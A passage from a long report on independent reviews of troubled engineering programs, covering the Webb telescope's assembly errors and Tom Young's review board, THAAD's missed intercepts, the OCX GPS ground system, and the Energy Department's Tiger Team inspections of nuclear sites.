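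In June 2016, a technician misinterpreted a step in a procedure and connected test wiring incorrectly. The wiring applied too much voltage to the pressure transducers, sensors that help monitor the fuel supply. An inspector should have caught the mistake, but took the technician's word that the wiring was right. The company had to install new sensors, and defective welds slowed the repair.

The third error involved the covers that protect the folded sunshield. The original fasteners had sharp ends that could tear the material, so engineers changed the design. Workers tightened the lock nuts only until they were flush with the ends of the bolts, which kept the locking mechanism from working properly. The fasteners stayed that way for several years, and in late April 2018, after a test that exposed the spacecraft to launch noise levels, inspectors found that some had come loose.

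NASA shared the blame for the fastener problem. Bridenstine admitted that the agency had never specified how tight the fasteners should be. Young believed that Northrop Grumman had written the new method into a procedure and given that procedure to the subcontractor that did the work. If so, an inspector who checked the work against the procedure would have approved it. Technicians on the Titan rocket had similarly followed a faulty drawing correctly when they taped the rocket's connector.

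Neither Bush nor the board put a price on each error. Bush attributed a delay of "several months" to the propulsion problems as a whole. The board's own figures allow a rough estimate for the fasteners, because it calculated launch dates with and without them. Both dates have a 70% chance of being met, and the project was spending an average of $34.7 million a month:

- Without the fastener problem: August 1, 2020
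- With it: March 7, 2021
- Cost of the difference: about 7.2 months × $34.7 million = $250 million

This was a forecast made while engineers were still investigating the problem, but it indicates roughly how expensive a badly fitted nut can be at this stage, when almost everything else has to wait for the repair.

Bush accepted that the company had contributed to the delays, but told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that the company's own team had found the problems. Bush thought some human error was to be expected on a telescope unlike any built before, and that the purpose of testing was to find it before launch. But Bush said the main cause of the recent delays was that folding and unfolding the sunshield took longer than anyone had expected.

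Young was less forgiving and told the committee that these were "problems we know how to prevent". That seems right for the valves, where a call to the manufacturer might have been enough. Bush also pointed out that the program had stayed on budget and on schedule from the 2011 plan until final assembly and testing. But the company probably used the wrong solvent and fitted the fasteners during those years. The reports of good progress were accurate as far as anyone knew, but any reviewer who relied on them would have missed both faults.

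### What NASA had seen before 2018

NASA's reviewers and managers had noticed the schedule slipping. GAO reported that poor schedule performance had lowered Northrop Grumman's rating in every fee period since April 2017. In March 2018 NASA postponed the launch to about May 2020 after the standing board found that assembly and testing needed more time. Young's board also thought a 2020 launch was feasible. Both estimates were out of date within weeks because the fasteners came loose.

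Nothing in NASA's account suggests that the standing board knew about the fasteners beforehand. The contractor itself did not know about them, so no briefing could have included them.

NASA's staff at the plant had a better chance of catching errors than the review boards did, but they saw only part of the work. Before carrying out a procedure, Northrop Grumman's engineers talked it through at a "tabletop" meeting. NASA managers attended only some of these meetings, at the company's invitation. NASA's lead engineers came only for particular activities. The Defense Contract Management Agency, which inspects contractors' work for the government, checked software and quality assurance part-time.

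A NASA engineer at the right meeting might have questioned an ambiguous wiring instruction. The problem with the fasteners would have been harder to catch, because NASA had set no requirement for the engineer to check them against.

Young's board found that Goddard's monthly reports and those to NASA's science directorate were broadly consistent, but that summaries for more senior managers could be read as playing down the severity of problems. Some of these summaries used yellow for a "minor issue", although in NASA's reviews yellow means that a problem may compromise the project's success.

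### Young's board

NASA set up the Independent Review Board in April 2018 and gave it two months. Its chair, Tom Young, had run Goddard and later been president of the aerospace company Martin Marietta. The ten members heard formal presentations, held informal discussions and interviewed selected people at several levels on the understanding that nobody would be quoted by name. They also asked Goddard, Northrop Grumman and the institute that would operate the telescope to each suggest ten ways to improve the chance of success, ignoring cost and schedule.

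The board reviewed the schedule thoroughly. It found that the schedule assumed a six- or seven-day week for about 70% of the remaining work and left no spare time before the observatory was due to ship. From July 2017 to March 2018, the project completed only about half of the tasks it had planned for each period. The board then ran a statistical analysis using its own estimates of how long tasks would take and what might go wrong.

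The review board also found confusion about who was in charge. Some people said Goddard's director was responsible for Webb's success, while others thought the director only supplied staff and buildings. They also disagreed about who the program director reported to. Interviews are probably the best way to find this sort of problem, because the disagreement may only become apparent when someone compares the answers.

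The board did not examine hardware in the same depth. When a congressman asked whether anyone had formally approved the fastener change, Young said he assumed so, but that the board had not gone through all the paperwork. The board also had not traced the history of each faulty part. It was trying to establish the telescope's current state and the work that remained.

Young gave Congress five causes for the 29-month delay from October 2018 to March 2021:

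- human errors
- embedded problems, meaning faults already built into the hardware that nobody had detected
- lack of experience in areas such as the sunshield
- excessive optimism
- the complexity of the system

The first two causes overlap, since the valves and fasteners were examples of both. The board did not divide the 29-month delay among the causes, so the list doesn't show how much of it better workmanship would have prevented.

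The review board estimated the added cost at about $1 billion by multiplying the 29-month delay by $34.7 million a month. NASA's own estimate was lower, at $828 million above the 2011 plan, which brought the total to about $9.7 billion including operations.

### Thirty-two recommendations

The board made 32 recommendations. It called for better procedures and training at Northrop Grumman, more staff for assembly and testing, and a single engineer in charge of getting the telescope working after launch. It also wanted the engineers who had designed each component to stay responsible for it until then, and workers to feel free to stop a task that looked wrong.

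NASA accepted the intent of all 32 recommendations from the Webb Independent Review Board. When the board reviewed NASA's progress in its *James Webb Space Telescope Independent Review Board Assessment Report* (2019), it judged 21 of the agency's responses appropriate, eight in need of more work and three inadequate.

Two of the three inadequate responses concerned Goddard's director. The board wanted the director to be responsible for every aspect of the project, but NASA reduced the director's role and gave headquarters more direct control. The board warned that this would significantly reduce the chance of success.

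The third concerned the rocket, an Ariane 5 supplied by the European Space Agency. The board wanted NASA either to make its Launch Services Program as accountable for the Ariane as it was for American rockets or to hire the Aerospace Corporation to take on that role. The program attended more European reviews but refused to accept accountability. A minority of the board thought NASA's response was appropriate because the agency now knew enough about the rocket to judge the risk and had achieved accountability in spirit.

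GAO reported that NASA did further work on most of the incomplete items and declared all 32 recommendations closed in October 2019. The board had disbanded by then, so the closures reflected NASA's judgment without the board's confirmation.

The government's presence at the plant grew considerably. By early 2020, NASA had five full-time staff there, and its managers attended all tabletop meetings. The Defense Contract Management Agency had 11 full-time staff on the project. In direct response to the wiring mistake, inspectors at Northrop Grumman now had to sign that they had personally checked the work.

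### The search for embedded problems

Young had told Congress that finding any remaining embedded problems would be harder than preventing new mistakes, because it meant reconstructing the history of each piece of hardware. NASA and Northrop Grumman both carried out audits. In one, engineers reviewed 832 drawings for fasteners that might work loose and found 19 that departed from the company's standard practice. Another audit found a metal stud that had received the wrong heat treatment, which the project kept because it passed a strength test.

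Perhaps the most useful audit examined the repair of the loose fasteners. The Webb Independent Review Board reported that the tests meant to qualify the new design were incomplete. Without the audit, the repair could have gone ahead on the basis of those tests. Instead, engineers corrected their model, estimated the forces more realistically and did more testing.

By February 2019, none of the audits had found a catastrophic error, but they were not complete. The project had mostly left out propulsion, electronics, and the telescope and its instruments, on the grounds that these had already been extensively audited or tested. Omitting propulsion was surprising because two of the three costly mistakes had occurred there. The board asked for a written explanation of what the project had left out and for an audit of the telescope and instruments.

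Two parts of the telescope's communications system malfunctioned in the spring of 2019 as engineers prepared for another test, and NASA traced one of the failures to a subcontractor's workmanship. The project also learned that 501 bolts in the observatory were of a type found deficient on another Northrop Grumman program. In September, one of the two mechanisms for firing a sunshield release device failed. The telescope had about 180 such devices, and the failure of any one could have ended the mission.

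These problems used up much of the spare time in the schedule. The table shows how the expected launch date moved.

| When NASA made the estimate | Expected launch |
|---|---|
| 2011 | October 2018 |
| March 2018 | About May 2020 |
| June 2018, after the fasteners came loose | March 2021, with 80% confidence |
| October 2019 | July 2021, with 70% confidence |
| Actual launch | December 25, 2021 |

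By October 2019, NASA estimated that it had only a 12% chance of launching in March 2021. The pandemic later added to the delay. Young had warned that the 2021 date left no time for another mistake or embedded problem that took months to fix, but such problems had been a major reason for the delays so far. Review boards are at their best on scheduling, but even there, an estimate that assumes no more bad surprises will probably be too early.

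### What the successful launch shows

Webb launched on December 25, 2021, and its sunshield and mirrors unfolded over the next two weeks. It began regular scientific work in the summer of 2022, so any remaining faults were not serious enough to stop it from working.

The success is weaker evidence about the review. Young had counted about 307 items that each had to work for the telescope to deploy. If they failed independently and each had the same chance of failing, the chance that all 307 would work is:

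- With a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure each: 0.9999³⁰⁷ = 97%
- With a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure each: 0.999³⁰⁷ = 74%

A telescope with parts ten times less reliable would still have deployed about three times out of four, so one success isn't enough to tell whether the extra checks made the parts more reliable. It also doesn't prove that the board was wrong about Goddard's director or the Ariane rocket, although NASA succeeded without following its advice on either.

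Tests before launch found the leaking valves and loose fasteners independently of Young's board. The board mainly helped by getting NASA more time and staff and by starting the audits, one of which found the gap in testing the fastener repair. That work was valuable, but nobody knows whether Webb would have failed without it.

### Orion's heat shield

NASA was less open about a more recent review. In 2022 its Orion capsule flew around the Moon without a crew, and its heat shield lost charred material in more than 100 places during the return. NASA investigated, and in 2024 it asked an independent team led by former flight director Paul Hill to review the investigation.

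In December 2024 NASA announced that gas had built up inside the outer material of the Orion capsule's heat shield and cracked it, and that the independent team agreed. NASA kept the shield already fitted to the next capsule and changed the route back through the atmosphere to reduce the damage. The public version of the team's report was heavily redacted, so outside engineers could read the conclusion but not check much of the reasoning. With Webb, anyone could compare the board's recommendations with NASA's replies and see where they disagreed.

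Four astronauts flew around the Moon in Orion in April 2026 and returned safely. The flight was a much more demanding test of NASA's decision than any review, but their safe return is little evidence of how close the heat shield came to failing, because the 2022 capsule also returned intact with a damaged shield.

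## Defense Department review panels and tiger teams

Outside reviewers give the Defense Department technical advice on its weapons but cannot stop a program. They work mainly through risk assessments that the law requires before major decisions, panels of retired officers and engineers, and tiger teams formed after something goes wrong.

*Title 10* of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Defense to conduct or approve a risk assessment for each major weapon program before Milestone B, when full engineering development begins, and again before production. The assessors must identify any critical technology or manufacturing process that nobody has successfully demonstrated in a relevant environment. Until December 2024, the law also required an assessment at Milestone A, before a program starts maturing its technology. There is less to assess at that point, but changing course also costs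 the least then.

The Pentagon's research and engineering office conducts independent technical risk assessments, or delegates them to a military service and approves the results. Each report supports a milestone decision, and the official who makes that decision usually works for the service that wants the weapon. As of March 2019, the services made these decisions for 80 of the 89 major programs, according to GAO's *DOD Acquisition Reform*. The Department of Defense's template for the reports, *Independent Technical Risk Assessment* (2020), includes a "for official use only" marking, so outsiders may never see the completed reports. Congress's defense committees can request them after a production decision.

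A Pentagon office charters a review panel when it has concerns about a program, rather than on a fixed schedule. The members serve for a few months and report to that office. Tiger teams are less formal. Either the Pentagon or the contractor can form one, and its findings may be used directly to make repairs. If a major program's cost growth exceeds a legal limit, an official with no responsibility for running programs must also analyze the root causes.

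### THAAD's six misses

THAAD (Theater High Altitude Area Defense) is a missile that destroys an incoming ballistic missile by flying into it. The Pentagon started the program in earnest after the 1991 Gulf War, with Lockheed Martin as the main contractor. After three preliminary flights in 1995, THAAD missed its target in all six intercept attempts. The causes below come mostly from the Congressional Research Service's *Missile Defense* (1999).

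| Date of the miss | Cause |
|---|---|
| December 1995 | Software error in the missile's electronics |
| March 1996 | Fault in separating from the booster |
| July 1996 | Overloaded sensor and signal processor |
| March 1997 | Fault in the system of thrusters that steers the interceptor |
| May 1998 | Booster fault, probably a short circuit in its steering |
| March 1999 | Fault in the thruster system again |

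After the fourth miss, three Pentagon offices asked the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that works for the government, to review missile defense testing. One office ran the missile defense programs, and another oversaw operational testing. Larry Welch, who later led the Broad Area Review of launch failures, chaired the 16-member panel. It met in late 1997 and finished its report in February 1998.

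The panel found the failures had come from parts engineers usually consider low-risk, according to Government Executive's *Rush to Failure* (1998). The panel blamed poor design and fabrication, weak preflight checks and pressure to test. Managers had limited testing to save time, which created what the panel called a "rush to failure".

Spring (1998) objected in *The ABM Treaty--Not Political Pressure* that the pressure came from an urgent threat of missile attack, not from politics. That may be so, but the rush had not saved time. A senator pointed out in May 1998 that THAAD was four years behind schedule.

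GAO had already recommended a slower test program in September 1997, so the panel's diagnosis was not entirely new. It probably carried more weight than GAO's because the missile defense office had helped commission the panel's report. According to Disarmament Diplomacy, the department decided against publishing the 76-page report, but it became public anyway.

The warning came too late for the next flight. By then THAAD had also been through a separate government review, which General Lester Lyles, the head of missile defense, described in the Department of Defense press briefing *Theater High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) Program* (1998). In the 14 or 15 months after the fourth miss, reviewers examined the design and the build records of the hardware. They found that some components had not been tested rigorously enough, and the program spent much of that time catching up on testing. Then,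 in May 1998, the missile went into a loop seconds after launch and destroyed itself. The likely cause was the mechanism that steers the booster's thrust, which had passed its tests during those same months.

The Pentagon had bought the missiles four or five years earlier, so improvements at the factory could not help them. Lyles thought stopping to build new ones would delay the program too much. A review conducted after the hardware is built can recommend more tests, but the faults may have to remain until a test happens to reveal them.

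Lyles's office sent Lockheed Martin a "cure notice", a formal demand that a contractor fix its performance. The company brought in a troubleshooter from its Denver division, asked Raytheon's missile engineers for advice and set up five review teams, which were in effect tiger teams. A reporter asked whether the government should be more involved, since these were mostly Lockheed Martin's own people. Lyles replied that every team included government staff and that he knew the leaders personally, including a former mentor. Knowing them gave him good reason to trust their competence, but it did little to guarantee their independence. The Denver division that supplied some of the experts also built the Titan IV, and one of those rockets broke up five weeks later.

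Lockheed Martin also agreed to absorb up to $75 million in costs if THAAD failed to hit three targets in its next five attempts. The Congressional Research Service noted that this arrangement emphasized finishing the tests early, which seems similar to the pressure the Welch panel had just criticized.

The sixth miss cost the company $15 million. Lyles had said in July 1998 that engineers had fixed the causes of the first four misses. But the sixth involved the same thruster system as the fourth, though the fault may have been different.

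THAAD finally hit its target on June 10, 1999, and again on August 2. The missile defense office credited better leadership, stronger technical support and stricter quality control. The reviews may well have contributed to all three, but two hits are weak evidence, since a missile that hits half the time has a one in four chance of hitting twice in a row. Lyles had said THAAD needed three hits to enter the next phase of development, but the Pentagon accepted two and canceled the remaining flights.

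### The contractors' own panels

In May 1999, after the Titan IV losses and THAAD's sixth miss, Lockheed Martin commissioned an outside team to review its space and missile business. Tom Young, who later led the Webb review, chaired the team. He had worked at Martin Marietta, which merged with Lockheed to form Lockheed Martin. Boeing also commissioned an outside review of its rockets that year.

| | Welch panel | Lockheed Martin's team | Boeing's committee |
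|---|---|---|---|
| Chartered by | Three Pentagon offices | The company | The company |
| Members | 16 | 16 | 6 |
| Chair | Former Air Force chief of staff | Former Martin Marietta president | Sheila Widnall, former Air Force secretary |
| Examined | Flight tests of several missile defense systems | Titan IV, THAAD and other programs | Delta rockets, an upper stage and other launch work |
| View of outside pressure | Pressure to test contributed to failures | Too much emphasis on cutting costs | Cost and schedule pressure played no part |

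Lockheed Martin's team had excellent access. It held multi-day reviews at the two main divisions and visited launch sites on both coasts, according to the executive summary from Lockheed Martin (1999). It also interviewed about 200 employees and 24 government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Finds Deep Flaws in Key Lockheed Unit*. A contractor can open its plants to reviewers without negotiating over a contract. Boeing named its committee's members and the programs they examined, but its announcement did not give the number of interviews or site visits.

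Although his panel worked for the contractor, Young described systemic problems at a joint news conference with the company's chief operating officer, Peter Teets, who conceded that "perhaps we have cut corners where we shouldn't have." The panel also asked for independent verification to be "truly independent". Warwick reported in Flight International that nobody had tested the software change behind that year's Milstar failure.

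Boeing's committee was less critical, praising the company's culture and blaming most of the failures on design engineering. It found that designers and manufacturing staff had misunderstood each other about how the taped connector was supposed to work, which fits the accident board's account. The committee's verdict on cost and schedule pressure is harder to accept, because the Broad Area Review examined some of the same failures and put much of the blame on premature cuts. The companies may have had different problems, but the announcement was Boeing's own summary, so it is hard to tell how critical the committee was.

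None of the three panels could order changes, so the results depended on what each sponsor controlled. The Pentagon could slow a test program or negotiate penalties, while the companies could reorganize their factories. Lockheed Martin had merged the group that checked quality with the one responsible for corrective action, and after Young's team criticized this, the company promised to separate them again. Boeing created "Responsible Engineers" to follow each component from its first design until after the flight. Unlike a repair to one missile, both changes could outlast the panels that prompted them.

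### OCX, a GPS control system

The Air Force began developing OCX, the ground system for controlling its newest GPS satellites, in 2010, with Raytheon as the main contractor. Independent reviewers recognized the program's problems early enough, but according to GAO's *GPS* (2015), the Air Force consistently overstated progress to the Secretary of Defense's office compared with the independent assessments it had received. By then OCX needed four more years and $1.1 billion more than planned.

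In July 2015 a special board looked for the root causes. The Department of Defense listed five:

- an unrealistic schedule when it awarded the contract
- Raytheon's failure to use proper systems engineering at the start
- poorly understood cybersecurity requirements
- a complicated incentive structure
- high turnover among government staff.

The diagnosis was useful, but the first two problems dated from the start of the work. GAO also wanted a more robust independent assessment. The department agreed with the idea but said it had already done enough.

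The Defense Digital Service, a small Pentagon office that recruited from Silicon Valley, gave more practical help. Raytheon had been taking 80 working hours, over more than two weeks, to build and test a unit of software and get the results. On the office's advice, the company automated the process and moved some testing to Amazon's cloud. The process then took three hours, Raytheon's program manager said in Defense News' *Amazon cloud, automation help resuscitate OCX program* (2017), adding that the program was back on track.

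GAO's *Global Positioning System* (2019) put the delay at about five years and the extra cost at $2.5 billion or more. The rollout of the new method had also run late and used up most of the spare time in the schedule. Automated tests can reveal defects within hours, but engineers were fixing them more slowly than planned. GAO recommended an independent assessment of the full schedule at the end of 2019, and this time the department refused outright.

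The Space Force, which had taken over GPS, accepted OCX from Raytheon in July 2025. Test officials said that it met all its key requirements except one for keeping accurate time. But the program office had to process multiple waivers and deviations to accept it, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), and the test officials supported acceptance even though they considered its resistance to cyberattack a high risk.

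OCX had passed most of its verification, but it failed validation when it was then tested with the rest of GPS, including the satellites and receivers. The tests revealed problems serious enough to endanger existing military and civilian service. The Pentagon canceled OCX on April 17, 2026, after it had cost about $6.27 billion, according to the U.S. Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control* (2026).

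Tiger teams and reviews can leave lasting capability behind, although in this case the most valuable result was a way to manage without OCX, the product they were trying to rescue. iTnews' *US Air Force studies new GPS ground system amidst Raytheon troubles* reports that officials at one Pentagon review agreed to speed up plans for running the new satellites from the old control system. The Air Force and later the Space Force kept improving that system for a decade, and it is now the replacement for OCX. The Defense Digital Service's offshoot in the Air Force also lasted, and was still working with Raytheon in 2017.

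### How often officials take the advice

Some panels review a program more than once, which lets them see which parts of their advice officials ignored. Welch's group returned to the national missile defense program, a separate system for defending the United States, in November 1999. According to Boese, in *NMD Program Again Criticized by Independent Review Panel*, the group found that a restructuring had reduced the risks, but that delays, management problems and hardware shortages remained. It was slightly less critical when it reported again in June 2000, and officials had evidently taken some of its advice.

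There is less evidence about the risk assessments. GAO found that by March 2019 the research and engineering office had completed eight assessments and approved a ninth that the Navy conducted. About 30% of the office's positions were vacant at the time. These figures do not show whether any of the assessments changed a decision.

The Defense Department's "middle tier" is a faster route for programs that it hopes to finish within five years, and these programs are generally exempt from the traditional acquisition policies. GAO's 2026 review found that 18 of 40 programs had entered the middle tier with immature technologies, which the risk assessments are supposed to identify. Nine had started with several such technologies and made limited progress in maturing them.

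GAO recommended in July 2026 that these programs either start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately. The department agreed, but its broader policy conflicts with the recommendation. It cut the staff of its operational test office before Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an overhaul of weapons buying in November 2025. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," Hegseth said, as quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

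## Energy Department Tiger Teams at nuclear weapons sites

The Energy Department's Tiger Teams were a much larger effort than the Pentagon's tiger teams, which usually formed after one program had run into trouble. Between June 1989 and July 1992, the department's teams inspected all 35 of its major sites, including its nuclear weapons plants and laboratories. They checked whether the contractors that ran the sites were protecting workers, the public and the environment, and whether the department was supervising those contractors properly. They did not check whether the weapons would work.

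### A policy of "least interference"

The department owns these sites, but companies and universities run them, as they have since the Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs. After the war, the Atomic Energy Commission gave its contractors wide freedom under a policy of "least interference", and secrecy kept outsiders away. Most federal and state environmental laws did not apply to the contractors until the 1980s, according to GAO's *Management Problems Require a Long-Term Commitment to Change* (1993). In 1974, OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, agreed to leave regulation of the sites to the commission.

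The Energy Department inherited this arrangement. In the early 1990s it had about 5,500 field staff to supervise 149,000 contract workers, and it relied on the contractors for basic information about their own performance. OSHA's *Evaluation of the U.S. Department of Energy's Occupational Safety and Health Program* (1990) reported several cases in which contractors had departed from federal record-keeping guidelines to keep their injury rates artificially low. The department judged safety programs mainly by those rates.

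By the late 1980s, neglect had forced the Energy Department to shut down reactors at Savannah River that made tritium for weapons and facilities at Rocky Flats that made bomb triggers. James Watkins, a retired admiral who became Secretary of Energy in 1989, blamed a culture that treated weapons production and a safe environment as incompatible. On June 27, 1989, he announced a ten-point plan to strengthen safety, environmental protection and waste management. One point created the Tiger Teams, although the first team had already been at Rocky Flats for three weeks.

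### Four weeks at one site

The Department of Energy's *Tiger Team Assessment of the Energy Technology Engineering Center* (1991) describes the method in detail. Rockwell International ran the center, a California site that tested equipment for liquid-metal technology. The inspectors there followed the same manual as those at the weapons laboratories, although the center was not a weapons plant.

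The team first asked Rockwell for documents, and the team's leaders visited for two days in February 1991. Rockwell and the department's San Francisco office, which supervised the center, had each been told to assess itself before the full team arrived.

The team worked on site from March 18 to April 12 in three groups. The environmental group compared the center's practices with laws, permits, department orders and good industry practice. The safety and health group checked the condition of the equipment, how safely people operated it, and whether workplaces met OSHA's rules. The management group looked for the causes of the problems the other two found.

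Team members watched routine work and emergency exercises, read earlier audits, and interviewed employees, subcontractors and regulators. Each group held a daily debriefing that site staff could attend. Before leaving, the team gave Rockwell and the department its draft findings to check for factual errors. The debriefings and draft review probably prevented some mistakes, but they also gave the people under inspection several chances to dispute the findings.

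The environmental group recorded 22 rule violations and 17 departures from good practice. The safety group recorded 138 "concerns" and 155 violations of workplace rules, more than half of which involved electrical safety.

The groups then traced these problems to contributing causes, such as missing procedures or poor training, and agreed on a few root causes. At this center, they concluded that the root causes were Rockwell's failure to grasp how much detailed work the new safety program required and the failure of the department's own offices to give safety enough priority. The team reported to the department, so its willingness to blame the department adds to its credibility.

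The team saw no need to shut anything down, but Rockwell suspended some work, including construction on scaffolding and the decontamination of two buildings, because of the findings. Rockwell and the San Francisco office then had to draft an action plan for the Secretary's approval. Such plans set out how, when and at what cost the site would correct each problem.

The team said the "openness and forthrightness" of Rockwell and the San Francisco office had helped it finish in a reasonable time. Both had told the team about known problems, starting with the first briefings. A team with only four weeks would presumably have found much less at a site that volunteered nothing.

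### 8,715 findings

The 35 teams reported 8,715 findings, an average of about 249 per site, according to GAO's *Corrective Actions on Tiger Teams' Findings Progressing Slower Than Planned* (1993). The findings ranged from hazardous waste in rusted, dented drums to out-of-date procedures. For one weapons laboratory, Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Action Plan to Tiger Team* lists 353 findings: 243 on safety and health, 82 on the environment, 18 on management and 10 on the laboratory's self-assessment. It also lists 436 violations of workplace rules.

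The Department of Energy's *Tiger Team Assessments Seventeen through Thirty-Five* (1992) analyzed the last 19 assessments together. The most common environmental problem was a lack of formal, written programs and procedures. None of the 19 sites could demonstrate that it complied with the federal rules on radioactive air emissions, because monitoring was too poor for anyone to be sure whether emissions exceeded the limits.

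Of the 58 root causes at these sites, 32 concerned a lack of commitment to safety, because managers still put research or production first. This fits what OSHA saw, but a cause so broad is hard to disprove and much harder to correct than a physical defect such as a rusted drum.

The department also warned readers not to compare sites by their number of findings. A site with no safety program in some area might receive one finding, while a site with a new program that lacked three elements might receive three.

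### What the sites already knew

GAO noted that the department and its contractors had known about many of the problems before the teams arrived. For example, Los Alamos, the New Mexico weapons laboratory that the University of California then ran, published a harsh self-assessment with 770 findings before its inspection in the fall of 1991. The assessment listed arrogance after fifty years of largely trouble-free science as one root cause, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos Lab Admits Major Faults, Lists Causes*.

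The inspectors checked how many of their findings already appeared in assessments by the laboratory and by the two department offices that supervised it. The table shows the results, from the Department of Energy's *Tiger Team Assessment of the Los Alamos National Laboratory* (1991).

| Who wrote the self-assessment | Fully identified | Partly identified | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos laboratory | 318 (40%) | 243 (31%) | 226 (29%) |
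| The department's Los Alamos office | 15 (15%) | 27 (28%) | 55 (57%) |
| The department's Albuquerque office | 6 (7%) | 21 (24%) | 61 (69%) |

The contractor did much better than its supervisors, although the comparison is inexact because the inspectors measured each organization against a different set of findings.

The overlap can't be used to estimate how many problems both searches missed, because capture-recapture requires independent searches and the inspectors had heard the laboratory's results before they began. The laboratory also wrote its assessment knowing that the inspectors were coming, so part of the program's effect may have been to make contractors write down what they already knew.

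A Tiger Team's visit to the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory was useful mainly because people acted on its findings. The department's resident safety representatives had already reported life-threatening hazards in construction work there, but they had no authority to stop the work, and it continued. In June 1991 the Tiger Team found serious violations at one of the construction sites, including the use of structures that earlier inspectors had reported. The field office and the construction contractor suspended the work only after that, according to the Department of Energy's *Tiger Team Assessment of the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory* (1991).

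Some federal and contractor employees in Idaho called the team's hotline but asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. The team confirmed their complaints. Interviews arranged through managers might not have revealed these complaints.

### Slow repairs

By the end of March 1992, the Secretary had approved action plans for 23 sites. GAO collected figures on their progress:

- Findings in the plans: 5,088
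- Corrected, according to the sites: 2,048 (40%)
- Corrected and verified by the department: 1,314 (26%)
- Due for correction by then: 3,017, of which 1,326 (44%) were late

The 40% figure combines sites at very different stages. Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles nuclear weapons, had an approved plan from August 1990 and had corrected 90 of 110 findings. Sandia's New Mexico laboratory had corrected only 11 of 390, but its plan was about a month old.

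The share of late corrections is more worrying. Officials blamed the delays on a shortage of money and staff, optimistic deadlines, and work that proved larger than expected. Argonne National Laboratory had planned to deal with most of its 298 findings within a year, although corrections could take up to seven years. About half of its corrections missed their deadlines. New rules, such as the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act and a department order requiring more emergency training, also added work.

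At the four sites it visited, GAO found that department officials were checking the contractors' repairs. Across the 23 sites, the department had sent back 126 cases, roughly one for every ten it closed, usually because the contractor had not dealt with the root cause or had done too little. GAO looked at the paperwork for these checks but did not judge whether the repairs were technically sound.

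The department was less careful with repairs that were its own responsibility. At Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington State, the field office closed findings against itself without an independent check.

In October 1991, smaller teams began returning to the sites, and they had completed six visits by December 1992. They found improvements but also continuing weaknesses in the systems for correcting problems, in written procedures and in the department's own oversight. At the Mound weapons plant in Ohio, the contractor rigorously tracked the Tiger Team's findings but not those from several other audits and reviews, evidently because it knew the Secretary was following the Tiger Team's work.

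Contractors had only a modest financial incentive to respond quickly to the Tiger Teams. The department was supposed to consider their response when it set performance fees, and it usually did. But the response was one of many factors, and GAO could not tell whether it had changed any contractor's fee. OSHA thought that nonprofit contractors, such as universities, had virtually no financial incentive to comply with safety rules.

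### Cost, paperwork and the first baseline

Laboratories and contractors had good grounds to complain about cost. Los Alamos's overhead spending on environment, safety and health rose from about $18 million in fiscal year 1985 to $60 million in 1991. This increase came before the laboratory had to correct the Tiger Team's several hundred findings, since the team arrived in the last days of fiscal 1991. Los Alamos was also trying to keep its overhead rate between 25% and 30% to compete with other laboratories for research money, and it left some safety work unfunded. The inspectors sympathized but objected to choosing safety work based on the budget.

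They also criticized the laboratory for having no good way to choose among hundreds of safety actions. That was true, but a long list of new findings made the choice harder.

Complaints about paperwork extended well beyond the Tiger Teams. Managers told GAO that the department's safety and security requirements were inconsistent, and that following one could mean violating another. Each of the department's assistant secretaries wanted safety plans in a different format. Many Tiger Team findings concerned missing documents, so the natural way to close them was to write more.

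The teams ranked safety concerns by severity. Category I meant a clear and present danger, and Category II meant a significant risk or a substantial breach of department orders. At the California center, only three of the 138 concerns were in Category II. But the reports did not list environmental and management findings in order of importance, and inspectors recorded some safety concerns about operations that were already acceptably safe. The team also classed 153 of the center's 155 workplace violations as "serious", so the label did little to distinguish among them.

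The main argument for the program is that it gave the department its first common baseline. GAO credited the teams with helping to establish it and with making people throughout the department more aware of safety. Earlier checks had been patchy. At Idaho, for example, the field office had never done an environmental appraisal of two of its contractors. The teams examined every major site in a similar way within about three years, which seems to justify a good deal of paperwork. The baseline described the kinds of problems but, given the department's own warning about counting, could not be used to rank the sites.

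The teams were independent of the sites but not of the department or its contractors. Contractor experts served on the teams alongside federal employees. Of the 13 people in the management group at Los Alamos, six worked for the department, five were private consultants and two came from outside companies. The group's leader came from the Idaho field office, which another Tiger Team had faulted that summer for weak leadership on safety. The department probably had little choice but to staff the teams this way, because it was short of technical staff and most people who knew nuclear sites worked for it or its contractors.

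### Oversight in 2025 and 2026

The department now has a permanent Office of Enterprise Assessments, which inspects sites, enforces safety rules and provides training. The office publishes its unclassified reports. In the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Year End Report*, the office says it aims to be "a respected partner" in improving the department's culture.

Contractors still run the sites, and they now find most of the recorded problems themselves. In a review covering fiscal years 2019 to 2023, the Department of Energy (2024) examined nearly 4,000 contractor safety issues through nine site visits. Contractors had found about 80% or more of their issues themselves, according to slides on the review published by EFCOG, an association of the department's contractors. This figure is not directly comparable with the 40% at Los Alamos in 1991, which was the share of the inspectors'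 findings that the laboratory had already fully identified. The newer figure is a share of all recorded issues, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

The contractors had managed three-quarters of the issues adequately. They were weaker at finding causes and at resolving complex problems on time, which had also delayed repairs in 1992. Six contractors had not worked out how to prevent a repeat of 90 cases in which equipment could not perform a safety function the site relied on.

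For nuclear buildings, the contractor also writes the safety analysis, and the federal field office approves it. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a separate federal agency, reviews this work and advises the department. In *Review of the Los Alamos Plutonium Facility Documented Safety Analysis* (2025), the board's staff examined a draft that the contractor had submitted in April 2024. Once approved, it would be the facility's first safety analysis written to a 2014 department standard.

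The department's inspectors returned to the same building to assess the management of its safety systems, and the Department of Energy (2026) published the assessment in May 2026. That assessment covered one facility, whereas the Tiger Team in 1991 had less than seven weeks for a laboratory of 43 square miles.

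## Contractor safety analysis and the loss of Columbia

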